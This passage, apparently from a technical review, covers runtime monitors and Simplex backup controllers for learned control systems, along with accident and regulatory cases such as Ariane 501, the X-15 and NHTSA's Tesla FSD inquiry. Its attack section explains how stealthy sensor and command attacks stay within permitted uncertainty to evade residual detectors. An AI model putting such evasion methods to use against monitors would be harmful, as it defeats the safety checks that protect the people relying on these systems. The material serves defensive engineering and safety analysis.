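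One of their examples is a robot climbing a hill. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, and the proof assumes that the robot slips backwards on one step in four. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on slips. With one possible stake, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9. At the assumed slipping rate, the average factor is $0.25 \times 1.3 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the expected capital does not grow. If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent over the whole run, whereas the chi-squared test's false-alarm rate applies to every step.

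If a steeper slope makes the robot slip in half its steps, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 38 steps. If the robot slips in 30 percent of its steps, reaching 20 with the same stake takes about 600 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a similar general bound, in which halving the average violation quadruples the number of observations that is enough to guarantee a given chance of detection.

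A violation can also be confined to part of the state space, such as a steep stretch of the hill. If the proof's condition still holds on average along the whole route, a monitor that weights all observations equally will miss the violation. In runs on three simulated control systems, a monitor that gives more weight to earlier observations from nearby states raised an alarm 84 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for monitors that ignored location.

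*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to certificates learned from data, and lets the engineer choose when the monitor is most sensitive. One setting requires stronger evidence early in a run, so that a drone's oscillations after take-off do not abort the flight. With a setting that reacts sooner, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rose from 5 to 13.6 percent in the paper's experiments.

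Cao and colleagues stress that their monitor does not predict accidents. The plant can move towards danger without setting off an alarm if its motion is consistent with the certificate's condition, because that condition makes an unsafe outcome improbable but does not rule it out.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies the certificate's conditions in the region around the current state, over a short look-ahead, and warns if they fail there. The monitor doesn't have to wait for evidence to accumulate.

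### Measured detection rates and delays

Recent experiments give an idea of how often monitors respond and how long they take. In robotics, for example, *RESCUE* (2026) uses two learned control programs to evaluate a monitor that counts the steps since a robot last made progress on its task.

| Monitor | What went wrong | Detected | Time of alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | commands 5% too weak | 12 to 19 of 50 runs | – | at most 5% of runs |
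| Giacobbe and colleagues | commands 20% too weak | 50 of 50 runs | median delay 1,349 to 2,264 observations | at most 5% of runs |
| Giacobbe and colleagues, location-weighted | 8% heating loss in a building | 50 of 50 runs | median delay 3,043 observations | at most 5% of runs |
| Giacobbe and colleagues, other versions | 8% heating loss in a building | 0 of 50 runs | – | at most 5% of runs |
| *Trivium*, squared residuals | more variable residuals | 20 of 20 runs | median delay 6 episodes | before the change in 3 of 20 runs |
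| *RESCUE*, first program | failed robot tasks | 88% | step 133 on average | 7.3% |
| *RESCUE*, second program | failed robot tasks | 52% | – | 7.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable, but small changes are hard to detect. With commands 5 percent too weak, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet every version of the monitor caught fewer than half of the runs. The average violation was a quarter as large as with commands 20 percent too weak, so under the bound of Giacobbe and colleagues, detecting it with the same certainty would take about 16 times as many observations.

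The delays can also be long, since 1,349 observations take more than two minutes at ten observations a second. That may be acceptable when performance declines gradually, but it may be too long for the unstable pole, whose tilt doubles about every seven steps. Fast instability does produce much larger violations, which shorten the delay. Whether the alarm comes in time then depends on the backup controller.

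Giacobbe and colleagues proved their false-alarm limit, assuming that the monitor's bounds on how far the certificate can change in one step are correct. Cao and colleagues checked theirs by simulation, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid certificates and a limit of 5 percent, no starting state produced alarms in more than 0.9 percent of its runs. When they added a disturbance that invalidated a certificate, 82 percent of the starting states produced alarms in more than 5 percent of their runs, and the highest rate for any state was 92 percent. The monitor was unlikely to detect the problem from the other 18 percent of starting states, which produced alarms in at most 5 percent of their runs.

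The robot monitor had no such theorem. Its designers set it for 5 percent false alarms on validation data, and it produced about 7 percent on new data. *RESCUE* also calculates the false-alarm rate above which stopping the robot and restarting the task at every alarm takes more time than ignoring the alarms. That rate was 1.0 percent in one case and 0.45 percent in the other, so ignoring the alarms was faster in both. Operators can therefore have good reason to switch off a monitor that catches 88 percent of failures, at least where a failure only wastes time. If a failure means a collision, a higher false-alarm rate may be worth accepting.

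### Attacks within the permitted uncertainty

A monitor has to tolerate every residual the design permits, or it will raise false alarms. An attacker can use whatever part of that allowance natural disturbances don't. If the pole's designer allows for draughts of 0.1 and the real draught never exceeds 0.02, someone who controls a fan can add a push of 0.08 at every step without triggering any residual test that stays within the design's limits.

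*Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, by Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha of Michigan State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, analyses this as a two-player game. The defender uses a predictive controller built from clean records, like the DeePC method described earlier, and tries to follow a target with little control effort. The attacker can alter the commands and recent sensor readings, and tries to make the result as bad as possible. The attacker knows the actual disturbance, while the defender knows only an upper limit on it. If no disturbance within that limit could explain the readings, the defender detects the attack and wins outright. The attacker therefore does best by choosing the most harmful manipulation that a disturbance within the limit could explain.

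In simulations, the defender controlled an object's position and velocity and assumed a disturbance of at most 0.01. The attacker did the most damage when the true disturbance was zero, and less as it approached 0.01, because the disturbance itself then took up more of the margin. A larger error margin reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more room to act undetected.

The defender's best response is to stop relying on detection and choose commands that work acceptably for every combination of attack and disturbance that fits the readings. Bhowmik and colleagues derive conditions under which such a plan is locally optimal. They note that if disturbances can completely mask an attack, the defender cannot detect it.

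For the pole with the fan, the harm is limited because the safety proof already covers every push of up to 0.1. With an exact model, the attacker can move the pole to 0.14 instead of 0.03. False sensor readings are more dangerous because they interrupt the feedback. If an attacker reports a tilt of zero at every step, the controller sends no command, the model predicts another zero, and the residual is zero. Meanwhile, the real tilt grows by 20 percent a step, from 0.1 to more than 2 in 17 steps.

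Murguia and Ruths prove more generally that an attacker who knows the model, the estimator and the test, and who can alter every sensor, can keep the residual just below the alarm level indefinitely. If the uncontrolled plant is unstable, the error in the estimated state can grow without limit. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also describes how such an attack can destabilise the estimator while every residual stays within its permitted set.

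If the plant is stable, the damage is bounded, and the bound is smaller with the cumulative-sum test than with the chi-squared test. Murguia and Ruths's formula gives a chi-squared bound about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large for two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 percent. The cumulative sum is also harder to evade, because the attacker has to know its current value, which depends on the whole history of measurements. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) studies attacks that, rather than avoiding alarms, trigger them exactly as often as normal noise does, so an operator used to a 1 percent alarm rate sees no change in that rate.

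### When safe and unsafe trajectories look the same

A better test might catch some of these attacks, but no test can catch the others. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) considers a system with a learned controller, a verified backup and a monitor that switches between them. The attacker can falsify up to $q$ measurement channels and influence the learned controller. Al-Eryani proves that, under certain conditions, a safe and an unsafe trajectory produce identical measurements.

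An example with two position sensors shows how. In one case, a car is 0.9 metres from the lane centre, which is unsafe, and an attacker makes the first sensor read 0.1. In another, the car is 0.1 metres from the centre, and an attacker makes the second sensor read 0.9. The monitor receives 0.1 and 0.9 both times. Any rule must treat both cases alike, as with the clean and poisoned files of Shinohara and colleagues, so it either interrupts a safe car or leaves an unsafe one alone. Less noise, more computing power or a perfect model would not change this.

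A third sensor would resolve the disagreement by majority vote. The general condition is *2q-sparse observability*, which Yan and colleagues also use for repairing data. It means that if any $2q$ channels are missing, the rest still determine the plant's state. The condition requires $2q$ because the monitor has to distinguish an attack on one set of $q$ channels from an attack on a different set of $q$. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to keep the plant safe without interrupting the learned controller while the state is still in its normal operating region.

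The proof that the condition is necessary assumes that the learned controller can steer the plant along the hidden trajectory. That assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations Al-Eryani examined, because they had too few actuators.

A monitor does not need the whole state, only enough to tell whether the plant is safe. Let $A$ describe the plant's dynamics, $C$ its measurements and $Hx$ the quantities that the safety limits apply to. The weaker condition is

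$$\mathcal{N}(A, C_{\Gamma^c}) \subseteq \ker H \quad \text{for every set } \Gamma \text{ of } 2q \text{ channels}.$$

The left-hand side contains the plant movements that the channels outside $\Gamma$ cannot detect, and the right-hand side contains those that leave the safety quantities unchanged. Any movement an attacker can hide must therefore have no effect on the safety quantities.

In Al-Eryani's simulation, a learned program balances load across a ring of six mobile-network cells. Six measurement channels come from handsets, which an attacker may own, and two come from counters inside the base stations. The network tolerates one false channel if every cell has a load limit, two if the limit applies to a single cell, and three if it applies only to the total load.

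With two false channels and limits on every cell, the attack succeeds in creating the ambiguity. Five switching rules responded to it as follows, with loads above 1 counting as unsafe:

| Switching rule | Highest load deviation | Switch to backup |
|---|---|---|
| Believe one estimate that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | never |
| Use an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | step 14 |
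| Switch as soon as the possible estimates disagree | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Switch when any possible state is near the limit | 0.58 | step 13 |
| The same rule, with an outdated estimate | 18.5 | step 18 |

Four of the five rules switched, three of them in time. But the safe trajectory produces the same readings, so each of those rules would have interrupted it too. Al-Eryani shows that the best compromise is to switch when any possible state is near the limit. Without noise, this rule never misses an unsafe state, but an attacker can force the backup controller to take over at will. The last row shows that the estimate also has to be current. The decoder needs several measurements to work out a state, and by then the plant's state has changed.

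Trusted sensors can remove the ambiguity. With a third trusted counter, the counters alone were enough to determine this network's state, so all six handset channels could be false without misleading the monitor. Two adjacent counters protected the ring better than two on opposite sides, although Al-Eryani warns that this may not hold for other networks.

With measurement noise, the condition has to hold by a sufficient margin. If the noise over the observation window has size at most $\bar v$, and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the remaining channels reveal the safety quantities, then states that fit the same readings can differ in those quantities by up to $2\bar v/\gamma$. On the simulated network, $\gamma$ was 0.913, and the learned controller was allowed to operate up to a load deviation of 0.2, with a switch at 0.3. Noise of 0.03 creates an ambiguity of 0.07, which fits within the 0.1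 gap between those two thresholds. Noise of 0.1 raises the ambiguity to 0.22, which exceeds the gap, so the monitor may have to interrupt normal operation.

An attacker whose model of the network is wrong by 1 percent leaves detectable traces in about 92 percent of random cases, and one whose model is wrong by 0.5 percent does so in about 76 percent. Model error can also lead a defender who fits the model to data to overestimate the system's security. With a fitted model whose error was about 0.14 percent, the standard calculation gave three as the number of false channels the network could tolerate, when the true number was one. An exact symmetry hides the attack in the real network, but any fitted model breaks that symmetry, so the calculation finds tiny differences that noise would hide in practice. Counting only differences above 0.001 gave the correct answer.

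## Limiting the harm by switching to a backup controller

After an alarm, another controller has to take over while it can still bring the plant back to safety. The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to tests of new controllers on safety-critical machines. According to Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) of NASA, it is becoming a way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into such machines.

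### How the switch works

A Simplex system has four parts. The *primary controller* does the normal work and may be a neural network. The *backup controller* usually performs worse, but engineers have shown that it keeps the plant safe if it takes over while the plant is in a certain set of states, the *recoverable set*. A monitor watches the plant, and a switching rule decides which controller's command the plant receives.

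Hobbs and colleagues describe a common form of the switching rule. Before each step, a program predicts the state that the primary controller's command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the program sends the command to the plant. Otherwise the backup takes over from the present state, which the previous check showed to be recoverable. As long as the predictions are correct, the plant never leaves the recoverable set, whatever the primary controller commands.

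Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or the program can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends safely. Simulation adapts more easily to new surroundings, because engineers only have to update its parameters. But the further ahead it predicts, the more noise and model error affect the result.

The rule must also specify when the primary controller regains control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the plant is safe, which can cause rapid switching and wear out the actuators. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

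A backup controller with a small recoverable set has to intervene often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore prepare several backup controllers and compute their recoverable sets during operation, as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the primary controller had learned by imitation.

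### How much time the backup has

A plant can still be within its safety limits when it is already too late for any controller to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash.

We can calculate the limit for the balanced pole, whose true growth factor is 2 when the model error is 0.8. If the actuator cannot produce a command larger than 1, the strongest correction changes a deviation of $x$ to one of $2|x| - 1$. This is no larger than $|x|$ only when $|x| \le 1$, which defines the recoverable set. Outside that set, the deviation grows even with the largest command.

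In the earlier comparison of alarm settings, the deviation reached 0.97 at step 7. It would reach 1.07 at step 8, so step 7 is the last from which the backup can recover. The two alarms came at steps 4 and 7:

| | Alarm at step 4 | Alarm at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation at the alarm | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Steps left before the switch must happen | 3 | 0 |
| Steps the backup needs to bring the pole upright | 2 | 6 |
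| Steps left if disturbances of 0.1 are possible | 2 | too late |

In the last row, the backup has to keep some of its force in reserve. The deviation after a full correction can be as large as $2|x| - 0.9$, so the recoverable set shrinks to $|x| \le 0.9$ and step 6 becomes the last recoverable step. If the backup takes over at step 7 against a steady push of 0.1, the deviation rises to 1.05 at the next step and keeps growing.

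The general condition is

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}} < T_{\text{leave}},$$

with all three times measured from the start of the excursion. $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the alarm, $T_{\text{switch}}$ is the further time until the backup's commands take effect, and $T_{\text{leave}}$ is the time at which the state leaves the recoverable set. For the pole, $T_{\text{leave}}$ is 8 steps without disturbances and 7 with them. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, split the matter into two proofs, which they automate. One establishes that the monitor checks the plant often enough, and the other that the recovery finishes within a fixed time.

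Weaker actuators leave less time to switch to the backup controller. If the pole's largest command were 0.8 instead of 1, the recoverable set without disturbances would be $|x| \le 0.8$, and even the alarm at step 4 would leave no steps to spare. *RAYA* (2026) warns that safety mechanisms can trigger too late under tight command limits. It trains a model to predict how close a recovery would come to the safety limit, so that the planner can avoid risky states earlier.

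Neither switching at the first sign of trouble nor switching as late as possible is always best, so *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time by optimisation. It weighs how recoverable the state is, how much the backup would improve on the present controller and how abrupt the handover would be.

### Alarms that come too late

Experiments suggest that alarms often come too late for recovery to work. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) audited the alarms and recovery procedures of three industrial test plants. Of the attacks that one existing detector caught, 72 percent had already pushed the plant past the point where its recovery procedure could work. For a second detector, the figure was 80 percent. In one case, operators closed the correct valve on a water tank, but it moved too slowly to prevent an overflow.

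The audit tool searches for exactly this weakness, so these percentages do not describe attacks in general. When two older tools generated the attacks, only 7 and 8 percent of them had this effect. The audit also found such a weakness in a working fertiliser plant, and the plant's engineers confirmed it.

*RESCUE* measured how long simulated robot arms had to recover before failure became likely. It restarted failed runs from saved points to find the last one where the robot still had at least an even chance of completing its task. For one learned program, only 14 of 66 failed runs had such a point when the program carried on. With a scripted backup, in which the arm pauses, backs away and tries again, 33 of the 66 did. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the backup as well as on the system being controlled.

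The last recoverable point with this backup typically came at step 64 of 220, but the monitor described earlier, which counts steps without progress, raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Part of the problem is that the chance of recovery often disappears early, so alarms at random times would also have been too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures.

A backup can also make matters worse. When the researchers weakened the program by adding large random errors to its movements, 51 of 87 failures contained a point from which the program could have recovered by carrying on, but only 41 contained a point from which the scripted backup could have recovered.

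### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, is a Simplex system in regular use. The primary controller is the pilot, and the backup is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

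Hobbs and colleagues explain how the designers chose when to intervene. The designers defined the *time available* as zero when the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds available would not bother an alert pilot. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet.

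The requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To avoid unnecessary interventions, the system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.

Auto GCAS shows that a late switch can work when engineers know the recovery manoeuvre well and have verified it in advance. With a learned component, it would also be hard to tell whether the information behind the prediction is still correct.

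### Keeping an escape available

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone address that difficulty for camera-based control in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway and had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. It was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings.

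In 20 demonstration runs without a backup, the weather was clear for 20 seconds before it began to rain. The network's estimates immediately became less accurate, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

The backup is to brake to a stop using only the measured speed, which does not depend on the camera. At every step, the controller calculates one plan to continue the taxi run and an escape plan to bring the aircraft to a safe region, here a standstill on the runway. The escape plan has to work for every permitted disturbance and for position errors of up to 1.3 metres and heading errors of up to 7 degrees.

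Both plans must begin with the same command, so carrying it out does not commit the aircraft to either plan. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the rest of the escape plan is still valid. Otherwise, the controller calculates a new pair of plans. The paper proves that a new pair always exists as long as the network's errors stay within the limits.

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to a score of how unfamiliar an image is. They used 100 runs in varied weather, in which the simulator supplied the true position, and tested the threshold on 900 more. With a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 percent of the runs in which the backup stepped in would otherwise have ended in failure.

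The safety proof holds only if the alarm sounds no later than the first step at which the network's error exceeds its limit, because the escape plan does not allow for larger errors before the switch. An alarm based on how unfamiliar an image is can respond that quickly, but one that adds up evidence over many steps usually cannot.

The probability of staying safe is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - D.$$

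Here $\delta$ is the miss rate the engineer chooses, $n$ is the number of calibration runs in which the network failed, and $D$ is the total variation distance between the failures in calibration and those in operation. Even if $D$ is zero, a 90 percent guarantee needs at least ten recorded failures, and a 99 percent guarantee needs at least 100. If the recorded failures all involve rain and snow and the aircraft then meets smoke, $D$ may be close to 1, in which case the formula provides no guarantee.

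Two drone simulations show why the controller has to plan the escape beforehand. In one, a drone's vision failed while it was landing. A planner that assumed reliable vision crashed the drone, while the planner with an escape plan flew it back up into open space. In the other, a drone had to cross a road and could land safely on either side but not on the road itself. The planner with an escape plan kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed the drone down, and crossed once it had found a safe path to the far side. A planner that waited until the failure to look for an escape had to land the drone on the road. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the detection of failures.

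### Recovery deadlines

A backup can also take over too readily. Some primary controllers can identify and correct a fault themselves, but they may briefly look as if they are failing. Shojaei (2026) studied this in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, using a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers actuator faults during operation.

When faults were within the range it had met in training, the learned controller recovered from 97.8 percent of those that made an actuator push the wrong way and 94.4 percent of those that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none. But a latched backup could suppress the learned controller even when the learned controller was capable of recovering.

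Shojaei's remedy is a *recovery deadline*, a time limit from conformal prediction that accounts for the controller's adaptation. Engineers can generally derive such a deadline from recorded recovery times, just as they derive an error margin from recorded errors. A controller that misses it probably needs help. With the deadline, the spacecraft's controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the backup still took over in cases where that controller did not recover.

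A deadline based on past recoveries reflects how long the controller needs, but the timing condition also depends on how much delay the plant can tolerate. A spacecraft pointing the wrong way may tolerate minutes of delay. The pole can tolerate only seven steps, so a deadline of ten steps would be useless even if the controller always met it.

The deadline also depends on which faults produced the recorded times. Outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57 to 67 percent of cases. Training on four times as much data from within the range made the result worse, and Shojaei concludes that variety in the training faults matters more than the amount of data.

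### Faults that reach the backup

A backup helps little if the fault that affected the primary controller also affects the backup or the monitor. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit a command and the fallback.

The model is an easy thing to share. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor that predicts the plant's future state from a nominal model. Suppose the pole's monitor uses the fitted growth factor of 1.2. With commands of up to 1 and no disturbances, the recoverable set is $|x| \le 1/(a-1)$:

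| Growth factor used in the calculation | Calculated recoverable set |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (the fitted model) | deviations up to 5 |
| 1.7 (the fitted model plus the error margin) | deviations up to 1.43 |
| 2.0 (the true value) | deviations up to 1 |

A rule that waits to switch until the system reaches the edge of either calculated set will act too late to keep the pole from falling. The middle row shows that this happens during an excursion even when the calculation allows for the full error margin.

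Calculating the deadline during operation has the same weakness. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) notes that this assumes a perfectly specified model, which is often unavailable then. The paper's method calculates the time limits in advance, so the running system does not need the model, but the certificate used to derive those limits still depends on it.

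Poisoned records can do more damage if engineers use them to design both controllers. In the attack that reverses the sign of every recorded tilt, a backup designed from those records would push the pole the wrong way. If it took over at a deviation of 0.73 and pushed at full force, the deviation would rise to 2.46 in one step. If a faulty sensor reports that the pole is upright, a backup that reads the same sensor will do nothing.

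The taxiing aircraft's backup controller needs only the speed, so it does not share the main controller's camera. Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume that the backup's measurement is always accurate. If water also disturbed the speed sensor, the proof would not apply.

A second copy of the same component protects against a broken part but not against a design fault, since both copies contain the fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or different types of sensor, which reduce shared failures. Some shared failures may remain, because dense fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

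Auto GCAS deals with shared faults by checking the subsystems it relies on and not intervening if one has failed. If it acted on wrong navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Not intervening is sensible when an alert pilot is flying, but it would leave a driverless vehicle with only its primary controller.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many designs assume that the system can always stop. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), for example, lists a certified braking manoeuvre as its first fallback and assumes that engineers have verified the manoeuvre for every state in which the robot may operate.

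A changed environment can undermine that assumption. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but it needs about 96 metres on ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared. If engineers verified the braking manoeuvre on dry roads, the recoverable set on ice is much smaller than the one they calculated.

Some systems brake even when they cannot verify that braking is safe. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery manoeuvre before carrying it out, and brakes if none passes. According to the paper, this last resort does not carry the same assurance as a verified manoeuvre. Braking may still be the best remaining choice, but a proof about the verified manoeuvres does not cover it.

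For other machines, stopping is dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a dangerous object. Depending on the task, it may be safer to hold still while supporting the load, retreat slowly or hand over to a human. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as the backup for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

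Recovery can also fail in industrial plants. Abbas and colleagues confirmed 392 attack scenarios in which it did. In 170 of them, the plant could still carry out the prescribed recovery steps, but those steps would have created a new danger elsewhere in the process.

A robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is not useful, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for researchers to report both the collision rate and how often each fallback runs.

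## Accidents, defect investigations and safety rules

Engineers relied on untested assumptions about operating conditions long before they fitted controllers to data. Such assumptions contributed to the loss of a rocket plane in 1967 and a rocket in 1996, neither of which had a learned component. The recent cases involve cars that depend on machine learning, and much less public information is available about them.

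### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry traced the loss to a single number that was too large for the software (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The Ariane 5 rocket measured its orientation with two inertial reference systems, each containing motion sensors and a computer. Both ran the same software, which came from the older Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but on Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off. The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767.

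Seven variables in this software could have caused such an overflow. The programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent of its capacity, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit exposed the problem.

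The software detected the failed conversion, reported a fault and shut the processor down. That is a sensible response to a random hardware failure if a healthy second unit can take over, but the backup unit had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow, which tore it apart. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes normal flight for 36 seconds and then the simultaneous failure of both units.

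The board blamed errors in the software's specification and design, and found the reviews and tests inadequate. When engineers later ran the software with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way. The board's recommendations included testing with realistic trajectories and making sensors keep sending their best estimate after a fault. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study for the French research institute INRIA, Le Lann (1996) disagrees that software engineering was at fault. He argues that the errors were in how the project captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and in the design of the onboard computing system as a whole.

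The margin here limited the size of a variable, not the error of a model. The failure still resembles an excursion, because a bound that held for one vehicle was reused on another and nobody checked it against the new conditions. The second unit didn't help because it was an identical copy.

### X-15 flight 3-65

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. No fixed gain suited both conditions, so one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised its own gain until a small, steady oscillation indicated that the loop was close to instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew. This depended on the control surfaces following their commands and on the gain falling fast enough when the aircraft returned to thicker air.

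On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system and added to his workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of the flight and entered a spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound.

The X-15 came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive but still high enough to recover. But an oscillation then developed in the pitch control and prevented the MH-96 from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently while it fell at 160,000 feet a minute. Near 65,000 feet the loads passed 15 times the force of gravity, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

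The control room was the backup for the pilot, who was himself the backup for the automatic controls, but the controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading and could not see that it was flying sideways. The joint NASA and Air Force accident board concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo, and that the adaptive controller then caused the break-up. The board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and medically testing pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

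The spin came first and took the aircraft into a state for which nobody had designed the controller, so the accident was not simply a failure of adaptive control. The failure was also much faster than the slow drift of gains that Rohrs and colleagues analysed in 1983, and left perhaps half a minute for anyone to notice the oscillation and respond.

### Tesla's camera monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies only on cameras to monitor the road, and low sun, fog and dust can impair them. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

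The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating that monitor since October 2024, starting with four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that can precede a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not a fault has been found in them. It lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

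In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. The investigators learned of more crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to the regulator a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. According to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary inquiry, Tesla announced in April 2025 that direct photon counting, a technique that changes how the system processes camera signals, eliminates the degradation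 caused by glare.

The timing of the handover to the driver was still unresolved on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla asking for four intervals (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026): from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Together with the driver's reaction time, these determine whether the handover can finish before a crash becomes unavoidable. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second, so if the driver needs two seconds to look up and brake, the car travels about 60 metres before it begins to slow.

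The regulator also asks how often the monitor misses poor visibility, how often it reports poor visibility wrongly, and how many training images show fog, glare or dust. It asks whether updates meant to reduce false braking increased the number of missed detections. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the regulator wants to know what studies supported that decision. A softer alert may annoy drivers less when it is false, but they may also fail to notice it when visibility is poor.

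A driver can serve as a backup only if they know they may have to intervene. NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, the agency quotes a post in which Tesla says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether such statements imply more capability than the system has. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras.

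Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. The letter still refers to an "alleged defect", and neither it nor the earlier documents state how much perception error FSD was designed to tolerate, so they cannot show that the system exceeded an error margin. They raise a more basic doubt about whether the monitor recognises the conditions it was built to detect.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

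Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the company has to decide in advance where they may drive. In 2026 it recalled them twice because they had entered closed freeway lanes.

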